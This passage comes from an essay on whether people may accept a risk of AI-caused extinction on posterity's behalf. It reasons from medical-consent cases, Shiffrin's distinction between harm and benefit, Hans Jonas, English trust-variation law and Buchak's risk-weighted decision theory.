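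One could object that humanity is dying too, only more slowly. A 0.2% annual risk of extinction adds up to about 18% over a century and 86% over a thousand years. Humanity could expect to last about 500 years at that rate, or about 5,000 if safe AI reduced the risk to 0.02% a year. Replacing 1,400 with 5,000 and 40 with 500 in Bostrom's simple calculation gives a limit of 90% on the acceptable risk from AI.

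The arithmetic is right, but it compares launching now with never launching. A patient whose disease will take about 500 years to kill her has time to find a better surgeon, so posterity's surrogate should still wait for a safer launch. The 90% limit would matter only if people had to launch now or never, or if safety had almost stopped improving. Even then, it would hold only if nobody found another way to reduce the background danger in the next thousand years.

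### When the experts disagree

The experts in Jonathan's case agreed that he would die without treatment but disagreed about whether the drug would help. Nobody disputed Mr T's figure of 5%. The England and Wales High Court could allow the treatment without resolving the experts' disagreement because b was so close to 100% that even a slim chance of benefit was worth a small risk.

People disagree about a, b and c in the case of AI, and changing any one of them can change the answer. Suppose a surrogate for posterity has two advisers who both put c at 2%. The first puts a at 2% and b at 20%. On those figures, any AI risk below about 18% would be acceptable, so she recommends going ahead. The second puts a at 20% and b at 5%, which gives a limit of about 3%, so he recommends against it.

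A small change in how much the surrogate trusts each adviser can reverse his decision on behalf of everyone who will ever live. If he trusts them equally, humanity's chance of survival is 87.2% with AI and 87.5% without it, so he should decline. If he gives the first adviser 60% of the weight, the figures become 89.0% and 86.0%, so he should go ahead.

He could try to find out why they disagree. Butler-Sloss discovered that Professor Will's pessimism rested partly on a mistake about when the mice became ill, which Dr Doh-ura could correct from Tokyo in an afternoon. Some of the disagreement about AI may also rest on factual mistakes that safety tests might correct. But some of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so there are no experimental results to check.

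AI developers could also argue that responsible experts support them, as Mr T and Dr Knight supported the drug. In Jonathan's case, that support showed that the treatment was not irresponsible, but the judge still had to find that it was best for him. She could do so largely because he had so little to lose. Neither of the surrogate's advisers thinks posterity has so little to lose. Even the first, who wants to go ahead, gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving without AI.

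## Averting harm and conferring benefits

Jonathan Simms's parents wanted a dangerous drug for him because he was dying. Suppose he had instead been healthy but unconscious after a fall, and a surgeon had offered to improve his memory at the same risk of bleeding in the brain. A judge would be very unlikely to agree, however useful the better memory might have been. The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks the difference between averting harm and conferring a benefit matters whenever we act on people who cannot consent. If she is right, much of what people hope to gain from advanced AI cannot help to justify its risks to posterity.

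### The broken arm and the gold

Shiffrin made the argument in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), a paper mainly about whether parents wrong their children by creating them. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Breaking an unconscious person's arm harms her, so it normally requires her consent.
2. A rescuer may still break her arm if that is the only way to save her from a worse injury.
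3. Nobody may break her arm without consent merely to give her something good, such as an extraordinary memory or twenty extra IQ points, even if she would end up better off.
4. The rescuer's justification therefore cannot simply be that the person ends up better off, since that is true in both cases.
5. What justifies the rescuer is that the broken arm averts a greater harm.

Shiffrin calls the extra memory a pure benefit, meaning a good that does not also remove or prevent a harm. She allows a weaker reading of the third step, on which harming someone for a pure benefit is much harder to justify, rather than always wrong.

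Shiffrin's best-known example concerns a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the already comfortable people of a neighbouring island. He cannot visit or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He tries to avoid hitting anyone, but knows that he might. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks the arm of Unlucky, who admits that the gold has left him better off overall but is not sure he would have agreed to the risk beforehand. Shiffrin thinks Wealthy has wronged Unlucky and owes him something for the broken arm, regardless of the gold's value.

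Wealthy could not ask for consent, and neither can people deciding about AI on posterity's behalf. Being unable to ask does not excuse Wealthy, because the islanders, unlike F, would have been fine without his help. He can at least apologise and pay for a doctor, but nobody could do either for posterity after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

### Can we separate harm from benefit?

Many philosophers put harm and benefit on a single scale, like negative and positive numbers, so that moving a person up the scale benefits them and moving them down harms them. On this view, a broken arm and $5 million add up to a large benefit, and it is hard to see what Unlucky has to complain about.

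Shiffrin rejects the idea that harms and benefits lie on a single scale. She thinks a person is harmed when what she has to live through seriously conflicts with her will. Pain, illness and disability are harms because they force her to endure things instead of directing her own life. Death is also a harm, unless she rationally chooses it, because it imposes an end on her. Someone with an ordinary memory is not harmed merely because she could have had a better one.

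One difficulty is that disappointed ambition also sets people's circumstances against their will. A man who has always wanted to be a concert pianist but has no talent may suffer more from this than from a broken arm. If his lack of talent is a harm, a surgeon who gave him talent would be averting harm, and fewer benefits would count as pure. A newborn raises the opposite problem, since a burn plainly harms it even though it hardly has a will for the burn to conflict with.

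The line also seems to move with people's expectations. Shiffrin made the islanders comfortable so that the gold would be a pure benefit. If they had been starving, the gold would have bought food and averted harm. Islanders who have enough to eat but cannot afford to send their children to school fall between these cases, and it is not obvious whether an education would save those children from harm or merely benefit them.

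These cases show that the boundary between averting harm and conferring benefits is vague, but it is still useful. The boundary between childhood and adulthood is vague too, and we still rely on it to decide who can buy a house. Preventing a death in a pandemic clearly averts harm, and providing a second holiday home clearly confers a benefit. The vagueness matters most for effects that people could reasonably classify either way, including some of the largest promised effects of AI.

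### Would a large enough benefit be different?

Suppose a doctor could make an unconscious patient much happier for the rest of her life by pricking her finger. Most people would probably think the doctor should do it. If they are right, an absolute ban on harming people for pure benefits is wrong, and Shiffrin's weaker claim, that such harm is much harder to justify, is easier to defend.

The ban looks even less plausible when it covers small risks as well as certain harms. An ice-cream van might run over a child, yet we let it drive around, even though ice cream confers a benefit rather than averting a harm. However, that risk is tiny, and the people who bear it can complain to the council or change the traffic laws. Leaders in AI describe a much larger risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua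 Bengio, who put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%.

Another objection is that we can explain why the rescue is permissible without any special rule about harm. Nearly everyone would agree to a broken arm if the alternative was death, so the rescuer can safely assume consent. People differ much more about whether they would accept a broken arm for a better memory. On this account, the justification depends on how confident we can be that the person would agree, so an improvement that everyone would accept could justify as much harm as a rescue.

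It is unclear which explanation is right, but they have much the same implications for posterity. We can be fairly sure that future people will not want to die in a war, but we know far less about whether they would risk extinction for greater wealth, especially since we do not know how wealthy they would be if the risk were not taken.

### What is at stake in the sorting

A surrogate who ignores Shiffrin's distinction can end up accepting enormous risks. In the earlier condition for lowering total risk, each future counts only for the chance that humanity survives in it. Suppose the surrogate also counts how good life would be, and let q be the quality of life after safe AI, compared with 1 without it. He would then develop AI if

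(1 − a)(1 − c)q > 1 − b.

If the background risk (b) is 10%, the residual risk (c) is 2%, and AI only protects people (q = 1), the highest acceptable AI risk is about 8%, as before. If AI would also make life 10% better, the limit rises to about 17%. If it would make life twice as good, the limit is about 54%. Even if posterity faced no other danger, a surrogate who expected AI to make life twice as good would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

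Bostrom also includes quality of life in his calculations for people alive today. If success would give people only 60 more years on average, doubling their quality of life would raise the highest acceptable AI risk from 33% to 67%. People may accept such a gamble for themselves, but on Shiffrin's view a surrogate is not permitted to accept the extra risk for someone else. He would be risking harm to that person in order to confer a benefit, as Wealthy did, but with much worse odds.

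Some of the hoped-for effects of AI are easy to sort into harms averted and pure benefits, and some are not.

| Hoped-for effect of AI | Harm it would avert | Pure benefit it would confer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer and smaller wars | Death, injury, loss of homes | None to speak of |
| Defence against pandemics | Illness and death | None to speak of |
| Cures for disease | Pain, disability, unwanted death | Better health than people need to live well |
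| Slower ageing | Frailty, unwanted death | More years of things people enjoy |
| Greater wealth | Poverty | Luxuries for people who already have enough |
| New kinds of work, art and leisure | Drudgery, for some | Richer lives |

On Shiffrin's strict view, only the items in the middle column can help justify the risk. Those in the right-hand column may still be excellent reasons to be glad if AI goes well, just as Unlucky is glad of his $5 million.

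Cures are the most important case of something that both averts harm and confers benefits. Bostrom imagines regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease has destroyed, which would spare patients a terrible harm. The same medicine might let a healthy woman of 90 live to 300. If she does not want to die at 90, her death is a harm on Shiffrin's account, and preventing it is like rescuing her. But preventing it also gives her 210 more years to enjoy, and it seems artificial to split one event into a rescue and a gift and count only the rescue.

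A surrogate for posterity can partly avoid this puzzle, because most of posterity will probably have the cures anyway. For example, a woman born in 2060 might, without AI, have a 20% chance of dying young from a disease that AI would have cured in time. If AI has a 10% chance of killing her at a similar age, it averts more harm to her than it threatens, even if it prevents no wars or pandemics. A man born in 2300, who would have the cure anyway, would get nothing in return for the same 10% risk. Curing disease can therefore strengthen the case for AI mainly for the next few generations.

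### What a leader may stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas drew a similar distinction two decades before Shiffrin and applied it to whole nations and to humanity. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, cited here in its Spanish translation, *El principio de responsabilidad*), he asks what people may stake in a gamble that affects others.

Jonas permits some gambling with other people's interests, as long as it is not reckless and does not risk important things for trivial ones. Strictly, he thinks, nobody should stake what belongs to someone else, but nobody could live by that rule, since almost everything we do affects other people, and so does doing nothing. He considers it much more serious to stake everything another person has, including their life, and thinks nobody may do that for his own advantage, or even to save his own life.

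Jonas allows a national leader to stake the nation's future when the danger is grave enough, as in a decision to go to war. The leader may do so only to escape a terrible future, not to reach a magnificent one, because, Jonas argues, people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

Jonas concluded that this exception does not cover the great ventures of technology. In a passage that Gabriel (2018) reproduces in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, he explains that people undertake these ventures to keep improving on what they already have, and at their most ambitious to create a paradise on earth, rather than to save what exists or remove something intolerable.

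Jonas limits the leader's exception. A leader who stakes his nation knows that if he loses, there will still be other people and a living world. Jonas forbids him to use any means that could destroy humanity, even to save the nation. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes the rule in English as saying that the existence or essence of humanity as a whole must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action". Without this rule, supporters of AI could argue that the leader's exception covers present people too, because AI that prevented a war or a pandemic would save what exists.

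Jonas made the same comparison as Bostrom 47 years earlier and gave the opposite advice. He thought an individual patient may be right to choose a promising but dangerous cure, while for humanity we have to prefer inadequate palliatives to a radical cure that might kill the patient.

Jonas also considered whether surrogates could consent for posterity. He argued that a leader may presume his people's agreement as their trustee, but that nobody can presume future humanity's agreement to its own non-existence or dehumanisation. Even if we could presume such agreement, he added, we would have to reject it, because humanity has an unconditional duty to exist, whereas an individual may have a right to suicide.

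This argument treats accepting a risk of non-existence too much like accepting non-existence itself. Jonathan's parents were trying to prevent his death when they agreed to surgery that might kill him. A surrogate who accepted a 5% AI risk to remove a 14% background risk would likewise be trying to keep humanity in existence. The duty to exist, if there is one, seems to support that choice.

### Gambling by doing nothing

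Bostrom's reply to the Russian roulette comparison also counters Jonas. Refusing AI would be a gamble with humanity's existence too, and Bostrom expects the background danger to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Jonas can hardly dismiss this reply, because he counts omissions as actions.

The same objection applies to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the rule that we should guard against serious possible harms before they are proved. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that these versions forbid every option, including inaction, whenever every option carries serious dangers. Hans Jonas, whose connection with precaution is discussed in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019), wanted us to treat a possible catastrophe as certain if it is bad enough and well-founded enough. If we do that with both AI and a future engineered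 plague, we can no longer use his rule to decide which to avoid.

Jonas had reasons to fear new technology more than familiar dangers. He argued that an untried experiment can fail in many ways but succeed in only one. Evolution's failures are tolerable because its steps are small and no single step puts everything at risk, but modern technology takes a few enormous steps and leaves little time to correct mistakes. He also thought that people are free to take the first step but lose control of the ones that follow.

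These are reasons to expect a to be high and to distrust anyone confident that it is low, but they do not show that a is higher than b. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports the author's surprise at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a reasonable gamble for humanity. If careful testing reduced a to 3% and b was 30%, keeping Jonas's absolute ban would leave humanity in far greater danger than breaking it. This objection probably defeats the ban, but it leaves intact his distinction between averting an evil and pursuing a good.

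Jonas also gives a reason to be careful about the right-hand column of the table. Future people might be perfectly content with comfortable lives in which AI made every important decision, but he would not take their contentment as proof that we had chosen well, because we would have helped to shape their wishes. He thought we have to preserve their ability to take responsibility for themselves, and that we would be most to blame if they lost it and never complained.

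### Compared with what?

Shiffrin can call dying in a pandemic a harm without comparing it to a baseline, even if pandemics have always killed people. But a surrogate needs a baseline to say how much harm AI would avert, because that depends on how many people would have died without it.

The baseline could be that governments carry on roughly as they do now, or that they do what they reasonably can with vaccines, disarmament and better disease surveillance. Suppose b is 10% on the first baseline and 4% on the second, and c is 2% on both. The highest acceptable AI risk is then about 8% if governments carry on as now and about 2% if they do what they reasonably can.

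A rescuer who could free the trapped woman by lifting a branch cannot justify breaking her arm by saying that she would have died if he had left her there. He has to compare breaking her arm with lifting the branch. Likewise, people who could choose disarmament have to compare AI with disarmament. But lifting the branch is not an option if it is too heavy for him and nobody will help. A single AI company is often in this position, since it cannot disarm anybody. A group of governments deciding whether to allow AI is not in this position, and should use the lower figure unless it has good reason to think that its own efforts would fail.

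People who agree on the baseline will still disagree about b. If the background danger grows, as Bostrom expects, so does the harm AI could avert, and the case for AI may be stronger in thirty years than today. Supporters of AI have a reason to choose a high estimate, and opponents have a reason to choose a low one. The surrogate should be wary of both, but he cannot count a harm as averted merely because someone can imagine it.

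### AI built for profit

Surgeons may operate for money, and patients are no worse off for it. Wealthy's motives do not seem to matter much to Shiffrin either, since Unlucky has the same complaint whether Wealthy is bored, selfish or generous. So the wars and pandemics that an AI would prevent could still justify a company in building it, even for profit.

Criminal law is somewhat stricter about justifications that a person did not know they had. In *R v Dadson*, an English case of 1850, a constable shot a man who was running away with stolen wood. The law allowed him to shoot an escaping felon, and the man was a felon because of his previous convictions, but the constable did not know that. The court upheld the constable's conviction. AI companies are not quite in his position, because they know about the protection their products might give, and many of them advertise it. But they have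 to be able to show that they are relying on that protection, rather than using it as a convenient justification afterwards.

They could show this in what they build and how they build it. Like the surgeon with the cut artery, they could justify only the danger that protection requires. That would not include releasing a system before its safety tests are finished to beat a competitor to market, or making it more autonomous because customers will pay more. Jonas rules out staking everything other people have for private gain, so profits cannot justify any danger beyond what protection requires.

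If safe AI would remove all other dangers, and building AI carries the 10 to 25% risk that Amodei has estimated, then protection alone could justify going ahead only if the background risk from those other dangers were higher than that. A developer who puts the background risk at 5% would have to admit to accepting most of the AI risk for some purpose other than protection.

### A narrower or slower AI

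Even a high background risk would not justify the most dangerous AI if a safer kind protected people nearly as well. A narrow system that only designed vaccines, for instance, would be less likely than a general superintelligence to take control of anything. Suppose the narrow system carried a 1% risk of catastrophe and cut the risk from other dangers from 10% to 5%. The total risk would be about 6.0%. If general AI carried a 5% risk of catastrophe and cut the risk from other dangers to 2%, the total would be 6.9%. The narrow system would be the better choice, even though it would protect people less well against the other dangers.

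If narrow AI cut the other dangers only from 10% to 9%, the total would be 9.9%, and general AI would be better. The choice therefore depends heavily on which dangers one has in mind. A narrow system that detects a new virus early is fairly easy to imagine, but one that talks two governments out of a war is much harder, since that takes knowledge of history, psychology and military technology, which is more or less what people mean by general intelligence. Narrow systems also have their own dangers, because a program that can design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus.

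Slower development is the other obvious alternative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes two sources of the risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. State hazard comes from having models of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes step hazard for its duration, but state hazard continues to build up.

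The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. If existing models carried a hazard of 0.0002 a month, the total over a ten-year pause would be 0.024, a probability of about 2.4%, on top of any danger from wars and pandemics. The pause would be worth it only if safety research reduced the danger of the later steps by more than this. The paper allows for such a reduction, since what researchers learn now also protects people from later, stronger models. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

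Narrower AI and slower AI are both close to what Jonas meant by palliatives. A surrogate who follows Shiffrin would not have to share Jonas's view that humanity must always prefer palliatives. But the surrogate would first have to estimate how much harm they would prevent, and then credit the more dangerous AI only with preventing the harm that remained.

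## Courts that consent for the unborn: the law of trusts

English judges regularly consent on behalf of people who do not exist yet. They do this when a family wants to change the terms of a trust, an arrangement in which trustees look after property for others (the beneficiaries) on terms set by the person who gave it (the settlor). A grandmother might give money to trustees for all her grandchildren, some of whom might not be born for another twenty years. If the tax rules change, everyone alive may want to rewrite the terms. But unborn grandchildren may be due a share too, and they cannot agree to give it up.

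Under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier*, an English case of 1841, beneficiaries can end a trust and divide the property as they like, without a judge's approval, if they all have capacity and own the whole fund between them. They cannot do this if another beneficiary might still be born.

### The Chapmans' tax bill

In 1952 three trusts that Sir Robert and Lady Chapman had set up for their family held about £77,000. Sir Robert was 72 and his wife was 65, and their deaths were expected to cost the trusts nearly £30,000 in tax. The main cause of this tax bill was a clause that let the trustees spend income on the grandchildren's upkeep as they saw fit. The adults wanted to remove the clause and asked the court to agree on behalf of three young grandchildren and any born later.

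In *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), the House of Lords held that judges had no power to change a trust on behalf of children, even if the change would benefit every child. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Simonds, said that a court's job was to see that trustees carried out a trust, not to improve it. He recognised only four exceptions. Judges could change the form of a child's property, for example from money into land. They could pay for a child's upkeep out of income that the trust's creator had wanted to save. They could approve a compromise when there was a real dispute about people's rights. In cases of "salvage", they could let trustees do something the trust did not authorise in order to rescue the property.

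Judges interpreted salvage narrowly. In 1897 some trustees wanted to borrow money to pull down and rebuild several houses. The Court of Appeal thought the plan was sensible and would make the estate more valuable, but refused permission because the houses were not falling down. Four years later, in *Re New*, the court let trustees exchange their shares when a company reorganised in a way the settlors had not foreseen. But it warned that judges would not be inclined to approve "transactions of a speculative or risky character".

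Before 1958, judges drew a line rather like Shiffrin's. They could save an unborn child's property from ruin, but they could not risk it, or even rearrange it safely, to make the child richer. Simonds admitted that the law might not be logical and left any change to Parliament.

### Completing the family's agreement

Parliament did so four years later. According to Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2000), in its *Report on the Variation of Trusts*, the Chapman decision had alarmed solicitors and accountants throughout the country, because taxes had changed since many large trusts were written. The *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* lets a court, "if it thinks fit", approve a change on behalf of:

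- children, and adults who lack capacity
- people who may become beneficiaries later, such as a future husband or wife
- "any person unborn"
- people who might receive income under a protective trust, which is designed to stop the main beneficiary from losing the money.

Except for people in the protective-trust group, the judge may approve a change on a person's behalf only if it would benefit that person.

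Talbot Rice, Avis and Sherwin (2016) explain in *The Variation of Trusts* that the judge consents for beneficiaries who cannot, so that all the beneficiaries have agreed, as *Saunders v Vautier* requires. Strictly speaking, this agreement changes the trust, not the judge. Adults with capacity must therefore consent for themselves, and one who refuses can block a plan that suits everybody else.

The trust in *Susan Mary Harvey & Anor v Pamela Van Hoorn* (2023) could benefit any descendant of the settlor's parents, who had five children and many grandchildren and great-grandchildren. The settlor's widow and son got written consent from all the adults in this group. The judge then consented for the children and for anyone who might be born into the family before 2069.

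The words "if it thinks fit" let a judge refuse for other reasons too. In *Re Steed* (1960), a man had left property in a protective trust for his housekeeper because he feared that one of her brothers would live off her. She asked to own it outright, but the Court of Appeal refused. According to a summary of the case, the court thought his worry was still justified.

The Act removed the old rule that judges could approve a change to a trust only as a rescue, so they can now approve one merely because it will give a child a bigger inheritance. For children who are already comfortable, a bigger inheritance is what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, so trust law gives surrogates more freedom here than she does.

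### The reasonable adult test

Few changes to a trust are certain to help everyone. In *Re Cohen's Will Trusts* (1959), the judge was asked to consent to a plan for people who would not benefit if one of the dead man's children died before his widow, who was nearly 80. This was unlikely but possible, and Mr Justice Danckwerts approved the plan. According to a summary of the case, he held that a court should be prepared to take a risk for a child that an adult would be prepared to take. *Complete Equity and Trusts* (Clements and Abass, 2018) applies this "reasonable adult" test to tax-saving plans, which also carry some risk.

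The test did not help the family in *Re Cohen's Settlement Trusts* (1965). Their trust was to be divided among the descendants alive when a particular relative died, and they wanted to use a fixed date instead to save tax. A baby born after that date, but while the relative was still alive, would get nothing. Mr Justice Stamp refused to approve the change, even though such a baby might never be born and the family as a whole would gain. He had to consider unborn people individually rather than as a class, and that baby could only lose from the change.

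The South Australian version of the Act requires that a change benefit each class of beneficiaries rather than each person, so a judge there might be able to approve one that leaves a few members of a class worse off. The Law Reform Commission preferred the English rule because it protects individuals better.

In *Re Holt's Settlement* (1969), a mother had the right to a trust's income for life, and her children would share the capital after her death. She offered to give up half the income for their benefit, but wanted their shares to become fully theirs at 30 instead of 21. Mr Justice Megarry had to consider a baby who might be born the next year and whose mother might die soon afterwards. That baby would have to wait until 30 and would gain almost nothing from the gift, since the mother's right to the income would have ended at her death anyway.

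Megarry still approved the plan. The baby in the 1965 case would lose merely by being born late, whereas a baby born to this mother would probably gain, and would lose only if the mother also died young. An adult in the baby's position would take that chance. A judge may therefore rely on the likelihood that an unborn person would benefit if born, but not on the likelihood that the person will never be born.

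Judges still apply the rule to children who are very unlikely to be born. In *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020), a 55-year-old man had two adult daughters. Another child of his could share in one of the family's funds only if born before the elder daughter turned 25, less than five months after the judgment. Master Teverson, who decided the case, had to assume that this child would be born. He approved the arrangement because the child would gain more from other parts of it than it would lose.

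A benefit does not have to be money. According to a summary of *In Re Holt's Settlement*, Megarry accepted the mother's evidence that young people should be settled in a career before they have enough income to live without working. But judges do not always agree that waiting is good for the young. Goldsmith's *Safe from harm* describes a 2011 case about a three-year-old boy called Rory, who stood to inherit about half a million pounds. A change to the trust would save £89,000 in tax, but his mother also wanted him to wait for the capital until he was 30. Mr Justice Norris refused, and later approved a version that gave Rory a tenth of the capital at 18 and the rest at 25. He held that a plan must always do more than avoid harm, and that the risks a court takes on a child's behalf should be minor.

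Insurance can make a risk acceptable to a court deciding on a child's behalf. The family in *Re Robinson's Settlement Trusts* (1976) wanted to divide a fund immediately instead of waiting for the mother to die. Her youngest child, a minor, might receive less under this plan if the mother died early. Mr Justice Templeman was willing to take a broad view of the child's prospects but not to gamble with them, so he wanted insurance on the mother's life to cover the possible loss.

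### A fourth grandchild

Suppose a trust holds £1.2 million for Margaret's grandchildren, to be divided equally among those alive when she dies. Her death will trigger a 40% tax, leaving £720,000. She has three grandchildren, and a fourth is possible but unlikely.

The family's first plan is to close the list of grandchildren on a fixed date and divide the money then, free of tax. The second plan keeps the list open until Margaret dies, but rearranges the trust at a cost of £20,000 so that no tax is due if she lives another seven years. If a fourth grandchild is born after the closing date, the shares would be:

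| | Each of the three living grandchildren | The fourth grandchild |
|---|---|---|
| Present terms | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| First plan | £400,000 | nothing |
| Second plan, Margaret lives seven years | £295,000 | £295,000 |
| Second plan, Margaret dies sooner | £175,000 | £175,000 |

Under the first plan, the three living grandchildren gain £660,000 between them, and a fourth, if born, would lose £180,000. An English judge would refuse the plan even if the chance of a fourth grandchild were only 5%, because the judge has to imagine that the child has been born, and that child would get nothing from it.

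The family could rescue the plan by buying insurance that paid £200,000 to any grandchild born after the closing date. At a 5% chance of one such birth, the insurer would expect to pay out about £10,000, so the policy should be affordable. A Canadian court approved a similar arrangement in *Westminster and Sullivan v. Royal Trust Co* (1972), where the insurance covered the trust's whole capital plus 10%. But the Irish commission mentions a case in which insurance was not enough to satisfy the judge.

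The second plan would probably succeed without insurance. If Margaret has a 10% chance of dying within seven years, each grandchild has a 90% chance of gaining £115,000 and a 10% chance of losing £5,000. Most adults would accept that, so the judge could accept it for the fourth grandchild.

### Would a judge approve advanced AI?

Nobody has asked a trusts judge to approve a risk of human extinction, and the 1958 Act covers only property. But we can ask how a judge would decide such a case under the same rules.

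The application would fail at once because the adults have not all agreed. Billions have never been asked, and some who have been asked want AI development to stop. Each adult beneficiary has a veto because part of the fund is theirs, but nobody may have a comparable veto over technology, just as nobody has one over traffic rules. If so, the Act is not much of a precedent for AI, because the judge consents for the unborn only to complete an agreement that the adults have already made.

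Judges have occasionally been less strict. In *A v B* (2016), Mr Justice Warren approved changes to three trusts without asking a wider group of possible beneficiaries, which for one fund may have included everyone else in the world. Talbot Rice and colleagues criticise the decision, and warn that weakening the protection for people who cannot consent could "empower the strong and obliterate the weak". Even if the decision was right, it would be a poor reason to ignore posterity, because the people Warren left out were very unlikely ever to receive any money, whereas future people have their lives at stake.

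If the adults did agree, the judge would consider each unborn person. Suppose a girl is born just before the launch of advanced AI and would otherwise live to 80. At Beckstead's rate of 0.16 percentage points a year, the background danger has about a 13% chance of killing her during her life. If it did, she would lose 40 years on average, so her expected loss is about 5.1 years. A 5% risk that AI kills her at birth, when she would lose all 80 years, is an expected loss of 4 years. If safe AI removed every other danger, accepting the AI risk would therefore reduce her expected loss by about a year.

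The result is easily reversed. She would be worse off if the AI risk were above about 6.4%. She would also be worse off at a 5% risk if safe AI removed only half the background danger, because her expected loss would then rise to about 6.4 years.

On the favourable figures, she is like the baby in Holt, who would probably gain but might be unlucky. If AI killed her at the age of one, she would lose everything, but nobody could have identified her beforehand as the one who would. On the unfavourable figures, the risk is a bad one for every girl in her position, and the judge would have to refuse.

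The answer also depends on how much the judge is supposed to know about her. Suppose she will have an incurable disease that would kill her at ten. The background danger then shortens her expected life by less than a tenth of a year, while the AI risk shortens it by half a year, so she should object unless AI would find a cure. Megarry treated the mother's early death as a risk facing any baby she might have, rather than imagining a baby whose mother was certain to die. If we likewise treat the disease as a risk facing any child, the earlier calculation stands. This seems reasonable, but someone who applies the one-by-one rule strictly could insist on asking for the sick girl's consent separately.

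The Irish commission describes a case establishing that a change can also benefit someone by helping a person they would want to help, such as their child. A man born in the years when AI adds more danger than it removes might likewise accept some of that danger to make his grandchildren safer. This qualifies the earlier conclusion that a surrogate could not accept a risk for one generation merely to protect a later one. But the judge would have to be confident that the man would want to make that sacrifice, which is harder when he would be giving up his life rather than money.

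Norris, who would take only minor risks for Rory, might not accept this risk even for the girl who comes out ahead. Adults sometimes accept a 5% chance of death from surgery, but usually because they are ill, and nobody would call it minor. The philosopher Lara Buchak would have the judge be more cautious than the reasonable adult test requires when nobody knows how the girl feels about risk.

Insurance cannot compensate anyone for human extinction. Margaret's fourth grandchild could be paid £200,000 because both the insurer and the child would exist when the claim was made, whereas neither would exist after extinction. The closest substitute is to make the catastrophe less likely, for example by spending more on safety tests, but that compensates nobody if the tests fail.

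### Money and lives

Judges in trust cases can take some risks because a mistake costs only money. If Rory's trustees had invested badly, he would have been poorer, but he could still have gone to school, found a job and perhaps sued them. This suggests that a judge should be stricter when lives are at stake.

But the judges in these cases never had to choose between two deadly options. If the court had done nothing, the Chapman grandchildren would at worst have faced a tax bill. The choice about AI is more like the one faced by Butler-Sloss, who had to weigh a dangerous drug against a fatal disease. Trust law shows how to be fair to each unborn person, but it offers little guidance on how large a risk of death that person may have to bear to escape another risk of death.

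A judge can also work out from a trust's terms what an unborn person is entitled to. Under Margaret's trust, a fourth grandchild is due £180,000. No document specifies how safe a world posterity is due, so a judge could not look up which baseline to measure AI against. Even if we hold the Earth in trust for our descendants, no settlor wrote down the terms.

Finally, a judge can refuse consent. In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* (1968), a settlor who had moved to Jersey wanted to move his family's trusts there too, which would have saved a lot of tax. The Court of Appeal refused. Lord Denning said the court's function was "to protect those who cannot protect themselves", and he thought the children would be better off growing up in England than being uprooted to avoid tax.

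Refusals like this are uncommon. The Irish commission quotes an English judge as saying that applications seldom fail for lack of benefit, though Talbot Rice and colleagues say that judges often send plans back for changes. Families know a judge will look at the plan, so they have a reason to make it fair before they apply. In one judgment published by The National Archives, the judge said he had written out his reasons so that the children and unborn people concerned would have an explanation of why he had let a trustee, in effect, eliminate their interests.

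Some people have proposed guardians for future generations, but no court or guardian now has the power to refuse advanced AI on posterity's behalf. A company that launches advanced AI because it is sure posterity would agree is like a family that shares out the trust money without asking the court and says the judge would have approved.

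## How much risk to take for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown

The reasonable adult test works well when almost any adult would take the risk. But suppose Margaret's fourth grandchild is due £180,000, and the family instead offers an equal chance of £400,000 or £100,000, an average of £250,000. Some sensible adults would take the gamble and others would keep the £180,000, so the judge cannot use the test to decide.

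Lara Buchak argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) that when we do not know how someone feels about risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. She applies this rule to future people, whose attitudes to risk are unknown. The rule could therefore count against developing advanced AI even if AI gave posterity better prospects on average.

### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

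In decision theory, utility is a number that measures how much someone values an outcome. To find an option's expected utility, decision theorists multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. According to the standard theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Buchak gives the example of a student choosing between music school and law school. Success as a musician would have a utility of 10 for her, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0. She has a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law. Music has an expected utility of 1 and law 0.99, so under the standard theory she should choose music. Buchak thinks law would be just as rational. The student has only one life, and she may care more about avoiding a bad one than about a small chance of a wonderful one.

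Buchak argues that two people can agree about how good and how likely every outcome is and still reasonably make different choices. This is different from a second million pounds being worth less to most people than the first, which the utilities already allow for.

Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula is

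u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The risk function, r, turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The weight never falls as the probability rises, and r leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 10% chance gets a weight of only 1%, so music school is worth 0.1 to the student and law school about 0.98. She would prefer music school only if success as a musician were worth more than about 98.

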